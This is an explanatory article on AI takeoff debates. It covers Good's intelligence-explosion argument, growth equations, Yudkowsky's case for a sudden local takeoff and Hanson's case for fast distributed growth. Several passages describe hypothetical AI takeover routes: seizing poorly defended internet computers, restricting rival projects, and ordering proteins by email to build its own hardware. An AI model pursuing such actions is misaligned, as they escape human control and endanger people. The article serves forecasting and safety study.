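# Competing views on AI takeoff: how fast capabilities will grow, whether they will jump, and how widely they will be spread

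## What the dispute over AI takeoff is about

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The debate about takeoff is separate from the debate about timelines, which concerns when human-level AI will arrive. Whether someone expects human-level AI in 2030 or 2070 does not determine whether they expect takeoff to last hours or decades.

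In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, debated the speed of AI takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Yudkowsky expected a very rapid rise in capabilities, while Hanson expected a gradual one. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the speed matters because a gradual takeoff would let people test weaker systems and correct their mistakes, while a sudden one would force them to prepare safety measures in advance, without trials.

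### Shape, continuity and concentration

People use the word "speed" to cover three separate questions about AI takeoff. The first is the shape of growth, since capability might grow at a steady percentage rate or at a rate that climbs as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. The second is continuity, or whether capability will pass through the levels that the earlier trend predicts or jump past them. Researchers call a jump far above the trend a discontinuity, and often measure it by how many years of progress at the past rate it equals. The third is concentration. In a local takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, while in a distributed takeoff many systems and owners advance together.

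Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), points out that a takeoff can be fast and still be continuous and distributed, and that it need not involve AI improving AI. A commenter on the forum post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* gives a numerical example. Suppose superintelligence requires only larger training runs, and that training a superintelligent system takes 10^34 computing operations, while training the first economically transformative system takes 3 × 10^33. Developers might close that roughly threefold gap in a year, with every model along the way on the trend line.

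Google DeepMind bases its safety planning on a similar combination of views. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company assumes that general capability will scale fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, and it also sees strong arguments that development could accelerate rapidly. Both can be true because the smoothness is relative to those inputs, not to time. If AI multiplied research effort a hundredfold within a month, capability could rise smoothly with effort and still appear to jump when plotted against time.

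Fast growth can also be widely shared. Ten thousand firms might sell AI services to one another, with world output doubling every month and no firm more than a few per cent ahead of its nearest competitor. The world would then change beyond recognition in a year. A discontinuity could also occur without any acceleration after it. A single insight might lift AI from well below human level to human level in one step, after which progress resumes its old pace.

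The three matters affect one another. If a laboratory is three months ahead of its closest rival and capability doubles every year, its systems are about 19% more capable by that measure; if capability doubles every month, they are eight times as capable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives this widening gap as a reason to expect winner-take-all competition. A belief about growth can therefore support a belief about concentration without settling it, since rivals may copy the leader or buy its technology.

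A takeoff could also happen before its effects are visible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates takeoff from diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. It describes a feedback loop inside AI laboratories that compresses years of progress into months or weeks before the results reach the market. An intelligence explosion is this kind of AI-driven speedup, in which years of progress take months or less.

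### Good's argument and its missing premise

The phrase comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. The classic statement is Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that many later writers date to 1965. His argument takes only a few lines, and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
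2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than the one they managed to build, namely itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the step repeats.
5. An intelligence explosion follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit, but Ord describes it as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom quotes this condition in *Superintelligence* (2014).

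The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5, because a chain of ever better machines need not produce an explosion. Capability could rise with each machine but never pass a ceiling, as the sequence 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on never passes 2. It could also rise without limit while each machine takes longer to develop than the one before.

Suppose each generation of machines does research twice as fast as its predecessor, and the first generation needs a year to design the next. If every improvement takes the same amount of research, the design time halves with each generation, and progress explodes. If every improvement takes twice as much research as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and each generation takes a year. If it takes three times as much, each generation takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about 38 years. The machines keep improving themselves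 in all three cases, so Good's conclusion holds only if we also assume that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find.

Carlsmith likewise writes that the assumption that feedback loops explode, rather than peter out, "requires justification". The term recursive self-improvement is therefore best used without assuming either outcome. It means AI helping to make better AI, which in turn helps more. Ord applies the term both to loops that explode and to loops that fizzle out, including those in which humans still do nearly all the work.

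Good's argument also leaves open whether capabilities will jump and how widely they will be spread. He wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine", but his reasoning applies equally to a thousand such machines in rival laboratories.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The three outcomes in the example above correspond to different kinds of growth, and a single equation covers many of them. Let A stand for some measure of AI capability, for instance algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level. Economists and AI forecasters often write

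dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly the current level of A feeds back into further growth. With p = 0 the level makes no difference, and A grows by the same amount each year: linear growth. With p = 1 the rate is proportional to the level, and A grows by the same percentage each year: exponential growth. With p above 1, each doubling of A more than doubles the rate. Doubling times then shrink by a constant factor, and the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth.

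The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and all reach 2 after one year.

| Years elapsed | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

Someone who measured only at the start and after one year could not tell the three quantities apart, because each would have doubled. The next doubling takes six months for the hyperbolic quantity, one year for the exponential one, and two years for the linear one.

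Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to reach infinity. People who use hyperbolic models expect them to fail before the date when the curve reaches infinity, because of some limit that the equation leaves out, but they claim the curve could fit well across a very large range of capability before then. Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. One of his examples is a measure that rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Whether real self-improvement would be hyperbolic depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes.

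In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) applied hyperbolic growth to computer hardware. He estimated that computing costs halved about every four years and supposed that the pace of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Adding as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones would therefore cut the halving time from four years to two. Cheaper computing would then let people afford more artificial scientists, who would shorten the halving time again.

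Ord reduces the idea to a simple series. Suppose that AI does all the research behind faster computers, and that the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The artificial researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If computers take two years to double in speed, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Most of that time looks uneventful. The computers are twice as fast after two years and four times as fast after three. The tenth doubling, which makes them 1,024 times as fast, comes about a day and a half before the end. Growth follows the same trend throughout, but anyone who checked only occasionally would see a jump.

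Solomonoff's own equations also include spending on the machines, so they give different dates. If one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they reach it after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth after 21.51, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years of his middle case.

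In Ord's series, every doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, which is a generous version of the premise missing from Good's argument. Ord notes that computer chips, by contrast, have required increasing amounts of labour and capital to keep up the pace of improvement.

### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

People define "slow" and "fast" takeoff differently. Bostrom's scale in *Superintelligence*, as reported by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has three categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow. An eighteen-month takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow on the 2026 one. Christiano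 defines a "slow takeoff" by economic growth, requiring world output to complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one.

Christiano's usage causes the most confusion, because those who expect a slow takeoff in his sense expect AI to matter sooner. They think systems below human level will already be very useful, so the world will change a great deal before the most powerful systems exist. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, points out that when the two curves are drawn on the same graph, the "slow" one is higher at every point, while the "fast" one stays low until shortly before the end and then shoots up. According to *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, the gradual path might even reach superintelligence sooner, because useful AI would contribute to AI research from an earlier stage. The post's author had long taken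 "slow takeoff" to mean one that lasts longer, and proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that this way of drawing the comparison treats the date of superintelligence as fixed, when that date depends on how AI progress works. On his graph, the gradual curve starts to climb a little before the sudden one peaks, but reaches the top later. He also rejects Christiano's description of the fast scenario, in which economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, so that no boom appears in the statistics.

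Even a "slow" takeoff would bring extreme economic growth by historical standards. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, suggests in its teaching material that output might grow by 10–30% a year before accelerating further. The world economy now takes about 25 years to double. It would take a little over seven years at 10% growth and under three at 30%.

"Slow" and "continuous" are also easy to confuse. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow takeoff", and tentatively interprets this as a takeoff that is both slow and continuous. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen prefers to talk about particular milestones instead of using these labels, partly because people who hear "slow" may assume that governments will be alert or that alignment will be easy.

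### Four positions

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about advanced AI, classifies the public views of Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano, along with a generic sceptical position. The table below arranges these positions by shape, continuity and concentration. The entries show only leanings. Christiano, for example, gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

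| | Shape of growth | Continuity around human level | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings | Jump | Local |
| Hanson | Doublings every few weeks to months, but no hyperbolic explosion | No jump | Distributed |
| Christiano | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete intermediate doublings that take about a year | No jump | Distributed |
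| Sceptics | No explosion; doublings take years or longer | No jump | Distributed |

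## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff in one system

Good's argument depends on machines getting better at finding improvements faster than the improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky offered several reasons to expect this in the blog posts of his 2008 debate with Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky (2013) then set out the argument more systematically in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identifies the central unknown as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to obtain better algorithms and faster or additional processors.

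He expects these returns to be large enough for "foom", in which one system goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time. He writes that once self-improvement sustains itself, reaching superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years.

### Five mechanisms

A cascade occurs when one development makes others possible. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky uses the human brain as his example. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago, yet many design improvements separate their brains. He guesses that in our ancestors, the task of modelling other minds, which chimpanzees also face, led to better self-modelling, which made further abilities possible. A gap can open this way without any single large step, because only one lineage enters the cascade.

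In a cycle, each completion of a process causes more completions of the same process, as in a nuclear chain reaction. An insight is a single discovery that makes many other problems easier. Place-value numerals, for instance, made later calculations simpler. An AI that found a comparable shortcut in the design of minds could gain more from it than from years of small adjustments.

Yudkowsky puts most weight on recursion, in which an optimiser rewrites itself. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries. But Yudkowsky points out that nobody could use these advances to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or improve the algorithms that the neurons run. All recorded technological progress came from brains of essentially the same design. An AI could change its own design and then use the improved version to look for the next change.

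Hanson asked why the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had not already set off such a process, since his team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to build better tools. In comments they reprinted, Yudkowsky answered with what he calls "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not improve their brains.

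In the simplest case of recursion, Ord's series, the researchers run on the computers they are improving. Yudkowsky's version starts with a doubling time of 18 months and so ends after 36 months. If computing speed s grows exponentially in the researchers' own time, and that time passes at a rate proportional to s, then ds/dt = ks², the hyperbolic case p = 2 of the growth equation. Yudkowsky regards the result as an illustration and does not believe the dates. He expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and points out that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons.

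The fifth mechanism is hardware overhang, which is spare computing power that a better algorithm can use at once. If progress in AI is held up by a missing algorithm, chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for it, and whoever finds it can immediately run a very large system or many copies. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. In 2013 he added a case that requires no new idea, in which a group with ample resources sees promising early results and runs an existing design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

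An overhang requires spare computing capacity, and the first capable AI might already occupy a large share of the world's computers. Yudkowsky admits he cannot rule this out, but replies that an AI with poor algorithms and enormous hardware has even more to gain from improving its algorithms. That may be so, but the speed of takeoff would then depend on how quickly the AI can find better algorithms, which is what is in dispute.

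Recursion is also why Yudkowsky distrusts forecasts that extend past trends. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, describes what engineers with human brains achieved, and he expects the curve to change if the engineers do. He borrows the point from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a regularity observed under one policy may disappear under another. A mind running a million times as fast as a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky finds it implausible that such minds would still need eighteen months to develop each generation of chips. Hanson considered these abstractions untested.

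### The nuclear pile

To show how a small change in returns can produce a large change in behaviour, Yudkowsky describes the first human-made critical fission reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The key number for the pile of uranium and graphite bricks was its multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to through fission. (This k has nothing to do with the constant in the growth equation.)

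If k is 0.9, a hundred neutrons lead to 90, then 81, then 73, and the chain dies out. If the pile has a steady supply of stray neutrons, the neutron level settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the supply alone would give, which is ten times at k = 0.9 and a hundred times at k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the level keeps rising and never settles.

Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so the team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, before adding the 57th. They drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count climbed and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

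At that point k was 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appeared. If the prompt neutrons, those released at the moment of fission, had been enough to bring k to 1.0006 by themselves, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took Fermi's pile 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

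So growth depends on whether each round of improvement leads to more than one further round, and on how long a round takes. For AI, the delayed neutrons correspond to slow investments such as chip factories. An AI is "prompt supercritical", in Yudkowsky's phrase, if it can keep improving by rewriting its code and renting more computers, without waiting for such slow investments. To show that a short round can matter more than a large return, he compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour. The second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the returns are reinvested.

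He matches three values of k to three futures:

| | Argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1, the "fizzle" | Search problems are so vast that exponentially more effort buys only linear gains | Millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before |
| k slightly above 1, the "combustion" | The world economy has long reinvested its gains and grown roughly exponentially | AIs take over work gradually, and the doubling time of the economy falls to between a month and a year |
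| prompt k far above 1, the "explosion" | An AI can reinvest in its own brain, which people never could | One system runs far ahead of everyone |

The fizzle depends on logarithmic returns. If an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and its gain is the natural logarithm of that work, it gains 6.908 units. Reinvesting them raises the total gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky attributes the second view roughly to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

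In the third future, an AI exhausts the quick improvements to its software and hardware, but by then it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the proteins to build molecular machinery, and soon has faster processors than any factory could supply. Protein folding was only an example, but it is now out of date. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system, largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, and the later steps in the scenario did not follow.

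Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. An AI that wanted to improve would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out. We also cannot work out k for AI from the pile. Fermi could predict the critical point because he understood neutrons and uranium, but Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well.

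### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's evidence that k is large comes from natural selection, the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Selection is slow. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s probability of spreading through a population of N individuals, and when it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do so. Selection also has no foresight, and the way it works did not fundamentally change while mammals evolved.

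If improvements to the brain had become steeply harder to find, the evolution of hominid brains should have slowed drastically. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this. He compares the roughly 3.2 million years between the early hominid *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. The second interval is shorter, although steeply diminishing returns should have made it many times longer. Growth in brain size over the period looks either steady or moderately accelerating.

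Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same gross anatomy. Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference lies in the algorithms, because selection can change an organ's size quickly and enlargement alone would not have taken millions of years. The brain also consumes about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had little value, selection would have favored smaller brains once better algorithms let them do the same work. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

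Yudkowsky then "folds in" the curve by supposing that the intelligence itself supplies the pressure to improve. Since steady outside pressure produced steady gains in intelligence, he argues, progress should then speed up. He concludes that a self-improving mind will usually face "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that it is either too weak to improve much on its own or it goes "foom" and improves explosively. He allows that some minds could improve themselves slowly and steadily, but only in a border region that may be narrow, and they would be moving towards the breakthrough.

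The effect of the folding depends on the exact shape of the curve. Suppose intelligence I rises as a power a of cumulative optimisation, and that optimisation now accumulates at a rate proportional to I. The growth exponent is then p = 2 − 1/a. If evolution's gains were strictly proportional to optimisation (a = 1), then p = 1 and growth is exponential. If a = 2, then p = 1.5 and growth is hyperbolic. If a = ½, then p = 0 and growth is linear.

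Yudkowsky thinks that selection for intelligence probably intensified during hominid evolution, so strictly proportional returns could explain an apparent acceleration. On that cautious reading, the fossils support exponential growth but provide no evidence about its doubling time. Growth could still be sudden if the doubling time were short enough, but the argument for that has to be based on the speed of computers and software.

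### What the inference assumes

The argument works only if the markers represent comparable amounts of cognitive progress, which we have no scale to check. It also requires that small gains in intelligence brought correspondingly small gains in fitness. Yudkowsky discusses one reason this might not hold. If individuals competed for the cleverest mates, even tiny cognitive gains would have brought large reproductive rewards, and evolution would have kept up its pace even as improvements became harder to find. An AI working on a research problem would get no such extra reward for small gains. Christiano, whom *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so the gap between them and humans shows little about a process that optimizes for that ability throughout.

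A further difficulty is that much of what people can do and chimpanzees cannot comes from language, writing and large populations. If our ancestors crossed a single threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, those gains will not recur. Yudkowsky accepts that there have been such thresholds but doubts that we have crossed them all. He suggests that humans may have barely crossed the one for communication, since we still cannot copy a skill from one brain into another. This shows that further large gains are possible, but not that an AI would find them quickly.

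The argument also infers the relative difficulty of each stage for engineers from its relative difficulty for evolution. Yudkowsky expects every stage to be easier for engineers, who can imagine a whole design and work backwards from it. They use freely rotating wheels everywhere, for example, while evolution has almost never produced one. But if some stages became easier by more than others, their relative difficulty would change. Yudkowsky considers a case in which engineers need eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. He says this is possible but would astonish him, because someone who had built the *Homo erectus* AI would already have built most of the *Homo sapiens* one.

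Finally, we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however unlikely that was, so Earth's history might include some extremely improbable steps. Yudkowsky draws on earlier work by Hanson, Carl Shulman and Bostrom to argue that such steps should be spread roughly evenly across the planet's history. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans would then be too short to contain one, and any such obstacle would more probably lie far below human-level intelligence.

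The evolutionary record gives a fair reason to reject the logarithmic fizzle, at least around the human level, but much weaker grounds for choosing between combustion and explosion.

### Why one system

Yudkowsky believes takeoff will be local largely because he believes returns will be high, and fast growth widens any lead. If one project is seven days ahead and its AI goes from human level to superintelligence in that time, the project can restrict its competitors before they catch up. In an extreme version, which Yudkowsky does not find plausible, a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, too soon for anyone else to find the trick.

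High returns favour the leader only if its discoveries don't spread to others. China grew faster than Australia because it could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with hominids because genes did not pass between them. Yudkowsky thought that AI projects in 2013 were more like chimpanzees and hominids, since their designs were so different that an improvement to one was of little use to another. He also expected a leading project to keep its results secret. If many similar AIs instead sold improvements to each other, each would get most of its progress from the rest.

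Even a project with a lead would have to outdo humanity's combined research effort, which Yudkowsky argues is smaller than it seems. Seven billion brains might perform around 10²⁶ operations a second, but few of them belong to scientists working on the relevant problem, and those scientists sleep, spend years in education and can share their thoughts only through speech and writing. His example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov took four months to beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. In a later note, Yudkowsky acknowledges that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example substantially.

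The remaining obstacle is that even a fast-thinking AI may have to wait for physical experiments, as astronomers wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers are the bottleneck more often than equipment. He still allows that the need to build new instruments could keep an AI from improving very quickly, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

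### What would set it off

Good's argument starts with a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thinks a takeoff needs far less, because natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, by searching through perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human computer scientists search far fewer possibilities but choose them far more intelligently. An AI might start a takeoff from somewhere between the two, with less insight than a good computer scientist but many more attempts, if it could use each success in its next search.

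Yudkowsky's upper limit for the point at which AI could drive its own improvement is an AI equivalent to the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. If such an AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His lower limit is programs that improve other programs, such as optimising compilers, which plainly do not set off runaway improvement when applied to themselves. His median estimate lies between these limits, and he says it rests mostly on ignorance. He also describes a world in which mice would be hopeless at redesigning mice, and human researchers would have to bring AI all the way to competence in computer science before it contributed much to its own improvement.

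Yudkowsky's prediction of a narrow border between bottleneck and breakthrough is one of the more testable parts of his case. It would count against this prediction if AI systems did a large and growing share of AI research for a long period while progress sped up only gradually.

### What he has revised

By 2013 Yudkowsky had given up one of his early arguments. As a teenager he had asked what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. He now thought that an AI would spread onto existing machines rather than wait for new ones, and he noted that the speed of individual processors had barely risen since 2004. He had also moved a little towards Hanson's view on how widely capabilities would be spread. Chess programs had improved faster once their authors began to share code, which persuaded him that a takeoff across many systems was "not completely unthinkable".

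Yudkowsky made a larger revision in response to deep learning, in which a large neural network learns its abilities from data. In written comments from September 2021, he acknowledged that during the 2010s deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He took the error as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his most confident claims. But the progress of deep learning also counts against part of his original account, because AI became capable across many tasks through larger training runs, before any system was rewriting its own design.

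In the same comments, he separated two claims that were often combined under the term "foom". He remained highly confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level could climb to superintelligence. He was less confident about weaker systems, though he thought the threshold for this climb might even be below human level. He was also less sure how fast ability would rise before that point, while developers are just adding computing power and training. He called this earlier period a "slide" and said his model put no firm limit on its speed. A gradual slide could still end in a sudden takeoff, so the steady improvement of AI models so far neither refutes his view nor gives it much support.

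In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still think AIs that build smarter AIs could create a very fast feedback loop, but their case for the danger no longer depends on that loop. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whether it came from rapid self-improvement or a longer series of ordinary advances, because people would get only one attempt at controlling it.

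## Hanson's case for fast growth spread across many systems

Hanson also expected machine intelligence to bring extremely fast growth, with a world economy that might double every few weeks, but he rejected the idea that one system would produce this growth alone. In the 2008 posts that he and Yudkowsky later republished, he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly.

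### Three growth modes and a possible fourth

Hanson bases his forecast on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted a curve to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years, treating history as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. Thousands of inventions appear during a mode without changing the growth rate much. Very rarely, a new activity grows much faster than the rest of the economy and keeps that pace even after it becomes most of the economy. Farming replaced hunting in this way, and industry then overtook farming.

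He combined the modes with a formula that allows either a sudden or a gradual change:

C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, each growing exponentially. When a = 1, the formula adds them. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. The best fit for the change from hunting to farming was a = 2.4, and these two modes competed for the same land and workers. For the change from farming to industry, the best fit was a = 0.094, which Hanson explains by saying that farming and industry helped each other.

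He also included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. The speed-ups in the table follow from his doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
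| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 so far |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, but he put industry's doubling time at 6.3 years once the slow change from farming was complete. If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as one of the previous three did, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In one case Hanson worked through, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

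Hanson's curve fits closely, with an average error of 1.7%. A simple hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's curve has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola only two or three, so a better fit is not surprising.

The early data are also thin. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a later study of long-run growth, describes Hanson as the first to look at output instead of population over such a long period. He relied mainly on figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had worked out early output from population estimates. Hanson had just two population estimates for everything before 10,000 BC, so the doubling time for hunting depends on very little data.

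The forecast also depends on how the modes are combined. A sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an error of 1.8%, but gives a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) had suggested between one month and four years. In the December 2000 version of his paper, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

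To test the method, Hanson refitted his curves using only data up to 1900. His preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. It placed the arrival of industry around 2060 and estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, very close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. However, both doubling times are estimates from the same model, and the world economy has never doubled in six years.

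Hanson presented the forecast to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He gave rounded doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years and expected the next mode to be 60 to 250 times faster, with a doubling time of a week to a month. But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The printed range fits the 6.3-year doubling time much better. Hanson wrote on his blog that the magazine's opening put the forecast "a bit too boldly" and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

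The blog post *Testing My Growth Model* restates the forecast in a form that could be proved wrong. Within a century or so, the economy should shift to doubling every month or faster, and the shift should take no more than five years.

### Why cheap machine labour would be enough

Hanson looked for an innovation that could raise the growth rate of an entire economy. Improving one sector would not be enough, because the other sectors would hold growth back. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that even radical nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. Wages accounted for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human workers would affect almost everything.

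Hanson's best guess for this substitute was whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The first machine might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth perhaps only thousands. He gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate. Manufacturers could produce new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which might double or quadruple growth by itself. The price of these workers would fall with the price of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Faster growth would also lead people to use computers more and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster.

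Hanson's argument requires only a very large supply of machine workers about as capable as humans, whereas Good's requires each machine to be a better designer than the last.

Hanson compared automation to a rising sea. The tasks people do best are the highest ground, the water rises as machines get cheaper or cleverer, and people keep the tasks that are still dry. Normally the sea covers a little land at a time. But copies of human brains would be about as good as humans at most tasks, so the remaining land would be almost flat, and a small further improvement or drop in cost would flood nearly all of it.

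If the change were only as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. It might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. By Hanson's account, the growth rate would jump far above its earlier trend across the whole economy, without any one firm pulling far ahead of the rest.

### The UberTool company

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which believes it has found a set of tools that can improve one another exceptionally fast. It plans to keep its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools often help people improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where each helps improve the next. But Hanson thought these bursts of mutual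 improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

Douglas Engelbart was the closest real example Hanson knew. Engelbart explained in 1962 how computers could form a set of rapidly improving tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. He argued that effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

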